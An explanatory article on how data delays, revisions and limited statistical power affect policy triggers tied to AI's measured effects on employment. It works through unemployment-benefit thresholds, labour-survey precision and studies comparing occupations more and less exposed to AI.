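# Detection lag and statistical power when monitoring AI's societal effects for policy triggers

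## What it means to tie AI policy to measured effects

Some proposed policies on artificial intelligence (AI) would take effect only once AI had measurably changed society. For example, a legislature might commit to extending unemployment benefits if the jobless rate rises, or a regulator might commit to tighter controls if accident reports pass a certain number. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have proposed similar ideas. Such rules let people who disagree about where AI is heading agree now on a response, but they work only as well as the measurement does. If the figures arrive a year late, or fluctuate too much to show a clear trend, the policy may start after the damage is done or when it isn't needed.

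A draft US bill from October 2026, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would tie the length of unemployment benefits to the unemployment rate. It was released by Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it as preparation for job losses from AI. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when the rate reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. If the rate started at 4 percent, more than 7.5 million additional people would be out of work before the 52 weeks applied, assuming a labour force of 170 million, roughly that of the United States.

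The drafters could have chosen other thresholds, such as those in an earlier bill. That bill would have given a state 13 extra weeks of benefits if any one of three conditions was met, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). The first was a state or national unemployment rate of at least 5.5 percent, averaged over three months. The second was a rise in the national three-month average of at least 0.5 points above its lowest level of the preceding 12 months. The third was an insured unemployment rate, which counts only people drawing unemployment insurance, of at least 5 percent. Starting from the same 4 percent unemployment rate, only about 850,000 more people would have to be out of work to meet the second condition.

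A trigger is a rule fixed in advance that specifies an indicator, a threshold and the action to take when the indicator crosses the threshold. In the Wyden bill, these are the unemployment rate, 8.5 percent and 52 weeks of benefits. A promise to "act if AI causes serious unemployment" leaves all three too vague to use, so people would have to argue about them during the crisis.

The main reason for writing the rule beforehand is that legislating after a warning sign appears may take too long. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), from a workers' advocacy group that endorses the Wyden bill, uses the example of the pandemic, when new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, compared with a previous record of 695,000 in October 1982. By then it was too late for the sweeping reforms that earlier commissions had recommended. Transformer, a publication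 on AI policy, similarly argues that if legislators wait for a warning sign about AI before they begin, and then need another 24 months, they may finish too late.

The pandemic's effect on jobs was obvious without a statistical test, because unemployment claims reached nine times the previous record. AI's effect might instead grow by tens of thousands of people a month, which would be hard to detect because employment figures already vary by that much.

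### Conditions on capability and conditions on harm

AI policy already had a template for such rules, called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a developer's model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have matching mitigations (measures that reduce the risk) working, and must delay deployment or even development until it does. The capability is called a "tripwire", and one example is the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test for this would be a full experiment with human participants, but that would be slow, expensive and dangerous, so developers mostly run easier tests. If a model fails these, that suggests it is still some way from the capability. Because the tests are approximate, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with mitigations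 starting when the tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

This approach is attractive because someone who expects the capability next year and someone who never expects it can sign the same commitment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the benefit as deciding who acts and how without predicting when. It also reports that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

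Policy triggers can depend on a model's capabilities or on observed harm. A developer can test for a capability before release and repeat the test as often as it likes. An observed-harm indicator measures damage that has already happened, such as job loss or reported incidents, so it changes only after people have been hurt. Many other factors also affect it, and nobody can rerun the economy without AI to isolate AI's effect. Capability is a leading indicator, meaning one expected to change before the harm does, but the harm may not follow. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk but still argues that policy has to prevent the worst harms rather than respond to them.

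Some thresholds fall between the two. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm the company expects, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Expected harm is still a forecast, however, and does not require measuring harm that has already occurred.

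Karnofsky did not think if-then commitments suited every risk. He thought harms that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that people may handle them better by noticing and reacting. Job loss seems to be a harm of this kind. A trigger on observed harm combines the two approaches, because policymakers wait for the damage to appear but decide the response in advance. Some people who are wary of regulating on speculation have supported this idea. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) recommended better tools for monitoring harms after deployment, and in the passage that Transformer quotes, its proposed blueprint would tie policy responses to "specific demonstrated harms" as well as to model capabilities.

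### False alarms, misses and where they come from

A trigger can fire when the effect it is meant to detect is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire while the effect is under way (a miss). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

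What counts as a false alarm depends on the action. None of the unemployment conditions above mentions AI, so an ordinary recession would meet them. That hardly matters for benefits, because people who lose their jobs need income whatever the cause. If the action were a tax on AI companies or a limit on deploying models, the same recession would produce an expensive mistake. One part of the Wyden bill does depend on cause. As Blake describes it, a Transition Wages programme would offer up to 26 additional weeks of support to people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Presumably somebody would have to decide whether technology was the reason each worker lost their job.

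Even a well-chosen indicator is delayed and noisy. Delay is the time an effect takes to grow large enough to see, plus the time agencies take to collect and publish the figure. Noise is movement in the figure unrelated to the effect, including chance variation in which households a survey reaches. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, the three-month average in the 2025 bill cuts random error by about two fifths (dividing it by √3) if each month's errors are independent, but when unemployment is rising steadily, the average shows the rate from a month earlier. The detection lag, the time between the start of an effect and the moment the data show it with the required confidence, therefore depends on noise as much as on publication dates.

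### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable effect

Suppose statisticians ask 10,000 randomly chosen people in the labour force whether they are out of work, and 400 say yes. The estimate is 4 percent, but a different 10,000 people might have given 3.8 or 4.1 percent. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For a share p among n people it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.04 × 0.96/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 3.6 to 4.4 percent. If the statisticians repeated the survey many times, 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

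Triggers usually concern a change, and an estimated change is noisier than an estimated level because both measurements contain error. With two separate surveys of this size, a year apart, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single survey, or about 0.28 points. Under the usual test, a change is "statistically significant" if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than 0.54 points. When nothing has changed, the estimate still crosses that threshold 5 percent of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

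Statistical power is the probability that the test finds an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If unemployment truly rose by 0.54 points, the estimate would land above the bar only half the time, because random error is as likely to push it down as up. For 80 percent power the true effect must sit far enough above the bar that 80 percent of estimates clear it. On a bell curve that distance is 0.84 standard errors. Adding the two distances gives the smallest true effect that the design finds with 80 percent power:

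minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

In the example, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.28, or about 0.78 points. A real rise of half a point would be statistically significant only about 44 percent of the time. The 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power are conventions. Raising power to 90 percent increases the multiplier to about 3.2, while testing only for increases lowers it to about 2.5. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people.

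The formula also gives a rough waiting time. If AI added 0.05 percentage points to the unemployment rate every month, which is 85,000 people in a labour force of 170 million, the rise would take nearly 16 months to reach 0.78 points. By then about 1.3 million people would be out of work because of AI, and the delay in publishing the figures would make the wait longer.

The same calculation applies to published research. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines whether employment grows more slowly where an index of AI hiring is higher. The standard error of its estimate is about 0.24 percentage points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of 0.67 points of annual employment growth for each standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) in the index. The paper's own best case is slightly higher, at 0.70, because the data fall into only 24 clusters. If those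 clusters hold less independent information, the minimum could be as high as 2.13. The main estimate was 0.47. Even 0.70 exceeds any employment effect that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation, so the design could not reliably have detected an AI effect as large as those.

This is why "not statistically significant" does not mean "no effect". Suppose the two surveys show a rise of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a rise of 0.7 points, or about 1.2 million people. The surveys do give good evidence against a rise of a full point. How much a null result rules out depends on the width of the interval, so a reader told only that a result was not significant cannot tell a precise study that found almost no effect from an imprecise one that could have missed a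 large effect. Policymakers who wait for significance in noisy data are in effect choosing not to act in the meantime.

Low power also distorts positive findings. If the true rise is 0.3 points and an estimate has to exceed 0.54 to be significant, every significant estimate in the example overstates the true rise by at least 80 percent.

### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

The national unemployment rate mixes AI's effect with everything else in the economy, so most studies of AI and jobs instead compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Exposure can mean how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much it is observed doing. A review of this research for Brookings calls the first "exposure" and the second "usage", and finds that many occupations rank differently on the two. Several clerical and office jobs, for example, have high potential exposure but low current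 use. Measures of potential exposure also differ. Some rely on human judgement and others on ratings by language models, and any of them can go out of date as AI improves. Misclassified occupations make a real effect harder to find. If a fifth of the jobs in each of two equally large groups belong in the other, the measured gap between the groups shrinks to 60 percent of the true one.

Researchers commonly compare the two groups using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group's outcomes from the change in the other's to remove whatever affected both alike. Suppose employment in the more exposed occupations falls from 100 to 97 after a new AI system spreads, while in the less exposed ones it rises from 100 to 101. If the more exposed group would otherwise also have gained 1, the estimated effect is −4. This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would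 have moved in parallel without AI. Brookings lists several reasons to doubt that, including over-hiring during the pandemic and differences in how far occupations suit remote work or depend on immigrant labour. The estimate is also less precise because it combines four averages. If each has the same independent error, the result has twice the standard error of any one of them, which raises the minimum detectable effect to about 5.6 times the standard error of a single average. Finally, the method measures only the difference between the groups, so any jobs AI destroyed in the less exposed occupations would be subtracted from the estimated loss, although they would count in full towards an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent.

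## How long an effect takes to appear in official statistics

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system to process routine claims, and one of its clerks eventually loses her job as a result. Many months may pass between the purchase and the first national figure that includes her, and much of that delay comes before a statistical agency has anything to count.

A company that adopts an AI system first has to connect it to its records, check its output and work out which tasks still need people. Meanwhile, a clerk may spend her day correcting the system's decisions instead of making her own, but she still has a job, so the employment figures do not change. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) calls the delay before such effects become visible "observational lag" and gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over transport while the same workers go on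 picking and packing.

A company that adopts AI may never lay off its clerks. If it just stops replacing those who leave, the effect falls on people it would otherwise have hired, who search for longer or take different jobs. If it does dismiss a clerk, she is officially unemployed only once she starts looking for work. The CPS, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, counts people as unemployed if they had no job in a particular week and had actively looked for one in the previous month (Beech 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*). People who have stopped looking are not counted as unemployed. A dismissed clerk who starts driving for a ride-hailing app is not counted either, because she has work.

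The reference week for the monthly unemployment rate is usually the one containing the 12th, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. A job lost just after that week isn't counted until the next reference week, four or five weeks later. Interviewing then normally takes ten days, and BLS publishes the rate about three weeks after the reference week ends.

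Monthly jobs data show what happened but not why, and economists often have to wait for more data before they can isolate a cause (Yank-Jacobs, *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, 2026). One obstacle is that no single survey holds the facts they need. Household surveys cover occupations but include little about employers, and business surveys generally do the reverse (American Economic Association, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The large annual business survey that covers AI use also takes a year or more to prepare. The Census Bureau runs a shorter survey every two weeks and publishes the results about a month after collection ends.

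### Speed against occupational detail

The US sources that report quickly contain little about occupations, which is the detail that most studies of AI and jobs need.

| Source | Frequency | Time to first figure | Revisions | Occupational detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | 5 days after the week ends, for new claims | The following week | None in the national total |
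| CPS (household survey) | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the reference week | New seasonal adjustments and population totals each year | Yes, but too few people in narrow occupations |
| Payroll survey | Monthly | 3 to 4 weeks after the 12th of the month | Twice in the next two months, then yearly | None |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Monthly | About 5 weeks after the month ends | The following month, then yearly | None |
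| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Quarterly | About 5 months after the quarter ends | In later quarterly releases | None |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months, according to Beech | Each quarter | None |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yearly | 6 to 11 months after the May reference date | None as a rule | About 800 occupations, pooled over three years |

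The weekly claims figures include only people who file for benefits, and Beech cites a BLS estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not file. JOLTS might show a hiring freeze, but only by industry. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from records that follow individual workers between employers. Those records would be ideal for studying displacement if they also included what work people did.

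Beech puts the delay for the occupational wage survey at about six months, although BLS did not publish the May 2023 estimates until April 2024. The larger problem is that each year's estimates combine six rounds of data collection, one every May and November for three years. BLS combines them to get enough responses for small occupations, but as a result most of the data in a new release are more than a year old.

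Britain publishes its unemployment rate later than the US but can count employees from employers' pay records sooner. The Office for National Statistics publishes the rate as a three-month average, so the figure it released in October 2024 covered June to August. On the same day it published an early count of employees for September, based on tax records. It could do this because British employers report each payment to the tax authority when they make it, whereas American employers send their wage records to the states only once a quarter.

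### The same layoffs in two surveys

Suppose companies buy AI systems in mid-September 2026, spend six months reorganising, and lay off about a million people on Monday 15 March 2027, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points. Suppose also that all of them start looking for work immediately, none finds any, and nothing else in the economy changes.

The layoffs miss the March reference week, which ends on the 13th. The next one runs from 11 to 17 April, and BLS will publish the April rate on 7 May, according to the schedule in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The increase therefore first appears 53 days after the layoffs.

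A trigger might take longer to respond. One of the conditions in the 2025 unemployment bill was a rise of half a point in the three-month average. The average for February to April would rise by only 0.2 points, because one of its three months includes the layoffs. The average for March to May, due on 4 June, would be up 0.4 points. The condition would first hold on 2 July, 109 days after the layoffs and more than nine months after the companies bought the systems. Sampling error, which this example ignores, could move the date in either direction.

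Now suppose the layoffs eliminated 12 percent of the jobs in one occupation, and somebody was looking for the loss in the occupational wage survey. The May 2027 estimates would be due around April 2028. Only one of their six survey rounds would come from after the layoffs, so they would show a fall of about 2 percent if every round counted equally. The estimated fall would reach 6 percent in April 2029, 10 percent in April 2030, and the full 12 percent only in April 2031, four years after the layoffs. With Beech's shorter delay, each of these dates would be about five months earlier.

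The real estimates would probably respond somewhat faster, because BLS scales them to recent employment totals for each industry. This helps if a whole industry shrinks, but much less if insurers employ fewer clerks and more engineers while keeping the same number of staff, a change AI might well cause.

### Revisions and the missing month

The first payroll figure for any month is provisional. BLS calculates it from the reports that employers send in the first 10 to 16 days of collection, then recalculates it in each of the next two months as more arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. The jobs report of 4 December 2026 lowered job growth for the previous two months by a combined 78,000, PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). September's gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000, according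 to Money Tracker Daily. A trigger set to fire when job growth fell below, say, 50,000 a month would have fired two months late for September.

A larger correction comes once a year, when BLS replaces its survey estimate for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records. This "benchmark" is slow because the records arrive late. In late August 2026, the payroll survey ran to July but the records ran only to the previous December, according to Berger's *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026). The benchmark for March 2025 lowered employment by 861,000, or 0.5 percent, according to BLS's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. BLS published it in February 2026, and it changed figures as far back as April 2024. BLS also releases a preliminary estimate about six months before the final benchmark, but this can be wrong by a wide margin. For March 2024,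 the preliminary estimate was a loss of 818,000 jobs, which overstated the final revision of 598,000 by 220,000. The preliminary revision for March 2026 was much smaller, at −79,000, according to Baker's *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (2026).

The benchmark corrects the level of employment but can misplace the date of a change. BLS spreads the correction over the 11 months before March, without working out in which month the survey went wrong, and carries it forward into later months (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the survey missed 120,000 jobs that all disappeared in February, the revised series would show the loss growing by 10,000 jobs a month from the previous April, so it would seem to begin ten months before it did. Anyone using that series to check whether employment fell after a particular AI model was released could get the order of events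 wrong. The insurance records would be better for this purpose because they contain a separate count for each month.

The unemployment rate has no such benchmark, but if the household survey behind it misses a month, the data cannot be recovered. Interviewers collected no CPS data for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. BLS could still gather October payroll figures afterwards and planned to publish them with November's, as PYMNTS's *BLS Cancels 2 Economic Data News Releases After Government Shutdown* reported, but it did not try to question households retrospectively. The September unemployment rate came out more than six weeks late, although interviewers had already collected the data.

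Without October data, nobody can calculate an ordinary three-month average ending in October, November or December 2025. If the 2025 bill had been law, two of its three conditions would have been undefined for those months unless it also said how to handle missing data. The gap also prevents researchers from following individual people from work into unemployment between September and October or between October and November. They normally do this using consecutive interviews. The CPS interviews each household for four months, stops for eight and then resumes for another four, as IPUMS's *A Missing Piece* explains. When interviewing resumed after the gap, only 64.0 percent of households responded, the lowest rate on record according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

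### When new jobs enter the figures later than lost ones

Delay can bias the evidence as well as postpone it, if job losses appear in the statistics sooner than job gains. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that this is likely with AI, because existing companies can cut labour quickly while new ones take years to start hiring. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

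They find some support for this sequence in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million on net. The losses also came early in the industries most exposed to automation. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had lost jobs at its older firms equal to 5.0 percent of its 1978 employment, with a standard error of 1.8. Newer firms had made up only 0.8 points of that. By 1998 they seemed to have made up 5.9 points, but the standard error was 7.2, so the evidence for the later recovery is weak.

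Their model has two "margins", or places where demand for labour can change. The first is existing production. A company gives a task to AI when that costs less than paying a person, including the cost of having someone check the result. If AI does a share a of the tasks, and checking takes a fraction v of the time the task used to take, the hours of human work for each unit of output are

hours per unit = 1 − (1 − v) × a

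Esposito and Zhang set v at 0.2 and assume AI does 20 percent of tasks at the start, which gives 0.84 hours. If AI's share rose to 25 percent, this would fall to 0.80 hours, a saving of about 5 percent.

The second margin is new products, which AI makes cheaper to start. Founders begin with their own unpaid work, which the model counts separately from hired hours. Hiring grows mainly after the product is finished and has customers. Total hired hours recover once growth in existing output and hiring for new products together add back the hours that AI saved.

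In the main simulation, the computing that AI needs becomes 50 percent more efficient, and the basic effort needed to start a project falls by 25 percent. The effect on hired hours depends heavily on how soon existing companies can sell more. If they can do so immediately, hours fall by 0.07 percent. If sales take time to grow, closing half the gap to their new level in about three and a half years, a sudden efficiency gain cuts hours by 4.6 percent at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, just before the fourth year, then recover by about the seventh and are 0.32 percent higher after 15 years. On a US payroll of 157.5 million, with no change in hours per worker, the largest fall would mean 7.2 million fewer jobs in the sudden case and about 360,000 fewer in the gradual case. The March 2025 benchmark revision was more than twice as large as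 the gradual case's job loss.

Esposito and Zhang then ask what a statistical agency would report if it recorded work on existing products immediately but work on new products late. They assume an exponential delay. If it averages two years, about 39 percent of the hours worked on new products appear within one year and 63 percent within two. True hours are the same in every row of the table.

| Average delay for new work | Sudden gain: largest fall | Sudden gain: years to recover | Gradual gain: largest fall | Gradual gain: years to recover |
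|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true path) | 4.58% | 3.1 | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 4.75% | 7.2 | 0.60% | 7.7 |
| 2 years | 4.75% | 11.5 | 0.84% | 9.3 |
| 3 years | 4.75% | 14.2 | 0.99% | 11.7 |

In the gradual case, a two-year delay makes the fall look almost four times as large as it is. A trigger set at a 0.5 percent loss of hours would fire even though the true loss never reaches 0.25 percent. In the sudden case, the delay barely changes the size of the fall, so the trigger would fire correctly. It might then stay on far too long, because the recorded recovery comes eight years after the real one.

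### Which assumptions matter

The bias depends on the statistics recording gains late and losses promptly, which Esposito and Zhang assume rather than estimate. Their one-, two- and three-year delays are also scenarios. BLS accounts for new firms before they enter the payroll survey's sample by adding a forecast of the net jobs from firms opening and closing, because both kinds of firm are hard to survey. Firms that have closed rarely answer questionnaires, so some losses are recorded late as well. If the survey were missing a lot of new work at firms with employees, the benchmark revisions should have raised the employment figures. They lowered them in 2023, 2024 and 2025 because the first figures had been too high.

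The evidence of delay is better for work outside payrolls. Esposito and Zhang report that the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. The Census Bureau did not publish the first figure until September 2026. Many of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show whether AI contributed to the increase. This evidence also doesn't quite match the delay in the simulation. Esposito and Zhang justify that delay partly by the time it takes for founders' work to become payroll, but their model already excludes founders' work from hired hours. The CPS counts self-employed people as employed, so a trigger based on the unemployment rate should be less affected by this bias than one based on payrolls.

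Hired hours also might not recover at all. In the model, people choose to work somewhat less as they become richer. If this preference is stronger and the gain is sudden, hired hours do not return to their old level within 25 years. The model also assumes that AI makes projects easier to start. Without that assumption, in the version where companies can expand sales at once, hours are 0.03 percent lower after 15 years, compared with 0.27 percent higher in the main case. Wages in the model also adjust freely, and they drop by 9 percent immediately when the gain is sudden. Real employers seldom cut pay that fast, so they might cut more jobs instead.

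The small dip depends on slow adoption. If the efficiency gain took two years instead of seven, the largest fall would be 1.1 percent, or 1.9 percent if existing products could not expand their sales.

### What job flows to early 2026 can show

To test the model, Esposito and Zhang compare employment changes across 72 US industries between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first quarter of 2026. They measure an industry's exposure by how many of its workers' tasks a language model could speed up. Industries one standard deviation more exposed lost an extra 0.85 percent of their 2019 employment, with a standard error of 0.98. The estimated extra loss was 1.1 percent at establishments that already existed and close to zero at new ones, both with standard errors of about 1.9.

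None of these differences is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.8 percent to a gain of 1.1 percent. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error of 0.98, or about 2.7 percent of employment for each standard deviation of exposure. The model's gradual case predicts a national dip of 0.23 percent, which this design has almost no chance of detecting. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that in payroll data their gradual case looks the same as AI having no effect.

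In the raw comparison, more exposed industries had lost an extra 0.57 percent of employment by the end of 2023, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. The difference shrank to 0.39 percent and was no longer significant once Esposito and Zhang controlled for industry size and broad sector. A trigger based on the raw figures could have fired because employment trends differ between sectors for reasons unrelated to AI.

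The data count against a sudden loss of 4.6 percent soon after ChatGPT's release, since a fall of 7 million jobs would be hard to miss in the national total. They are much less informative about smaller losses. US employers added 7.4 million jobs and cut 7.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026*. A dip of 360,000 that built up over nearly four years would add about 24,000 to each quarter's job cuts, an increase of about a third of one percent.

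The figures were also seven months old when BLS released them on 28 October 2026. If the model's seven years began with ChatGPT's release, the low point would have come around September 2026, six months after the period the data cover.

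## The smallest effect labour surveys can detect

The CPS can show job losses in one occupation that industry payroll figures miss, because it records workers' occupations and the last jobs of the unemployed. But it reaches few people in any one occupation, so chance differences in who answers can hide a substantial loss of jobs.

### Who the CPS reaches

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey try to contact about 60,000 eligible households a month, the same number as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent since then (BLS, *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, 2026). Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, compared with 2,100 twenty years ago. At the current ratio, about 49,000 respondents represent the whole labour force of 170.7 million, and a net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the unemployment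 rate by 0.1 percentage points.

BLS said in June 2024 that it would cut a further 5,000 households from the sample to save money (Bloomberg Law, *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints*, 2024). The American Statistical Association notes that a larger 2025 budget then let BLS keep the existing sample.

Falling response rates have harmed the survey more than that cut would have. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of households took part in 2013 but fewer than 70 percent in 2024. The rate hit a record low after the 2025 government shutdown. By February 2026 it had recovered to its declining trend, but only because households that had joined before the shutdown were answering more often than expected. Those that joined afterwards have mostly answered less often than expected, and the earlier ones will all have left the sample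 by January 2027.

A smaller sample makes the estimated unemployment rate noisier. If the people who drop out of the survey are more likely to be jobless, the estimate will also be too low, and a larger sample would not correct that. Miller and Pitts cite research from 2021 in which people who said they were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews, but GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that studies by agency staff found only limited effects on accuracy. A constant bias would hardly affect a trigger based on a change in unemployment, but a growing one could hide part of a real increase.

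### Why 49,000 respondents are worth about 29,000

According to BLS's *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test*, the unemployment rate had to change by 0.27 percentage points between April and October 2026 to be significant at the 90 percent level. That threshold is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error of the six-month change is 0.16 points. No household was in the sample in both months, because each one takes part for four months and then has eight months off. The two readings are therefore nearly independent, and each has a standard error of about 0.16/√2, or 0.12 points. This is larger than the error given by the formula for a simple random sample, which at October's unemployment rate of 4.1 percent is √(0.041 × 0.959/49,000), or 0.09 points.

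A simple random sample of about 29,000 people would be as precise as the CPS. The CPS loses precision partly because it interviews whole households in selected areas. When a local factory closes, several respondents may lose their jobs together, so each extra interview in that area adds less information. BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) explains that the survey also has to meet precision targets for each state and for the country. It therefore interviews more people in small states than a national estimate would need.

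The survey rotates its households but keeps three quarters of the sample from one month to the next, which reduces the standard error of a one-month change to 0.13 points. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were significant, according to BLS's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. The fall of 0.11 points in November 2026, which Berger (2026) covers in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, was only about half the size needed for significance. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) notes that three-month changes give a clearer signal, because a real trend has had longer to build up while the significance threshold rises only to 0.25 points. Little or none of the benefit from overlapping households remains over six months or more, when a gradual effect of AI would be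 easier to see.

### The minimum detectable change for three groups

The standard error for a smaller group can be estimated by scaling the national figure. For a group of N million people with an unemployment rate of p, it is approximately

standard error = 0.12 × √[(170.7/N) × p(1 − p)/(0.041 × 0.959)]

The table applies this to all workers, to the quarter of the labour force most exposed to AI, and to exposed workers aged 22 to 25. The 3 percent rate for the exposed quarter comes from the Anthropic study described below. The size of the young group (3 million) and its rate (6 percent) are assumptions. The last two columns compare two months with no households in common, using the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 × √2 times the standard error of a single month.

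| Group | Respondents a month | Standard error, one month | Minimum detectable change | People that represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 49,000 | 0.12 points | 0.46 points | 780,000 |
| Most exposed quarter | 12,000 | 0.20 points | 0.79 points | 340,000 |
| Exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | 860 | 1.05 points | 4.1 points | 120,000 |

The scaling probably slightly overstates the error for the exposed quarter. For university graduates, who make up roughly two fifths of the labour force, it gives an error of about 0.15 points, whereas BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives 0.13.

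In a smaller group, the unemployment rate has to rise further before a survey can detect the change, but that rise takes fewer job losses. Looking only at exposed workers therefore helps if AI's effect is concentrated among them. For the youngest exposed workers, though, unemployment would have to rise from 6 to about 10 percent before two monthly surveys could reliably detect it.

Halving these limits takes four times as many respondents. To detect a rise of 0.4 points in the exposed quarter instead of 0.79, the CPS would need about 240,000 households a month at today's response rate. Researchers can also lower the limits by averaging over many months, but they then have to wait for those months of data.

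### Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) used the Current Population Survey (CPS) to look for higher unemployment among workers exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory are economists at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they could measure exposure partly by what people use Claude for.

They began with a government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations, and with ratings from 2023 of whether a language model could make each task at least twice as fast. A task counts as covered if a model could speed it up that much and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Covered tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and those where it assists a person get half. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. For example,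 if workers spend 50 percent of their time on automated tasks, 20 percent on assisted tasks and 30 percent on uncovered tasks, the occupation's observed exposure is 60 percent.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are at zero. Actual use is far below what the ratings suggest is possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covers only 33 percent. The measure has some support from outside Anthropic, since BLS projects slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. But the measure leaves out other companies' models, so some workers may be in the wrong group.

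Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who score zero. The gap between the two groups has changed slightly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also tried other cutoffs for the exposed group, from the top half to the top 5 percent, and used records of unemployment insurance claimants instead of the survey. None of these checks clearly showed higher unemployment among exposed workers.

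From the confidence interval, they estimate that their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, which they call a ballpark figure. A 1-point rise across a quarter of the labour force is about 430,000 more unemployed people, or 0.25 points on the national unemployment rate. That might not be detectable in the national rate either, because a six-month change has to reach 0.27 points to be statistically significant.

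The true limit may be higher, for two reasons. If 1 point is the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant, surveys would miss a real rise of 1 point half the time, and 80 percent power would require a rise of about 1.4 points. The estimate is also an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If the difference had grown steadily from zero, its average would be half its latest value, so by the time the average reached 1 point, the current difference would be 2 points, or about 850,000 people.

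The paper gives two scenarios that the method should detect. In a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce would double from 3 to 6 percent, adding about 1.3 million unemployed people and 0.75 points to the national rate. In the other, every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce would be laid off, which would raise unemployment in the exposed quarter from 3 to 43 percent and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent. That rise would be obvious without a difference-in-differences analysis. The method is most useful for a smaller rise that exceeds its detection limit but would look like an ordinary economic fluctuation in the national figures.

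### Why the number of occupations can matter more than the number of people

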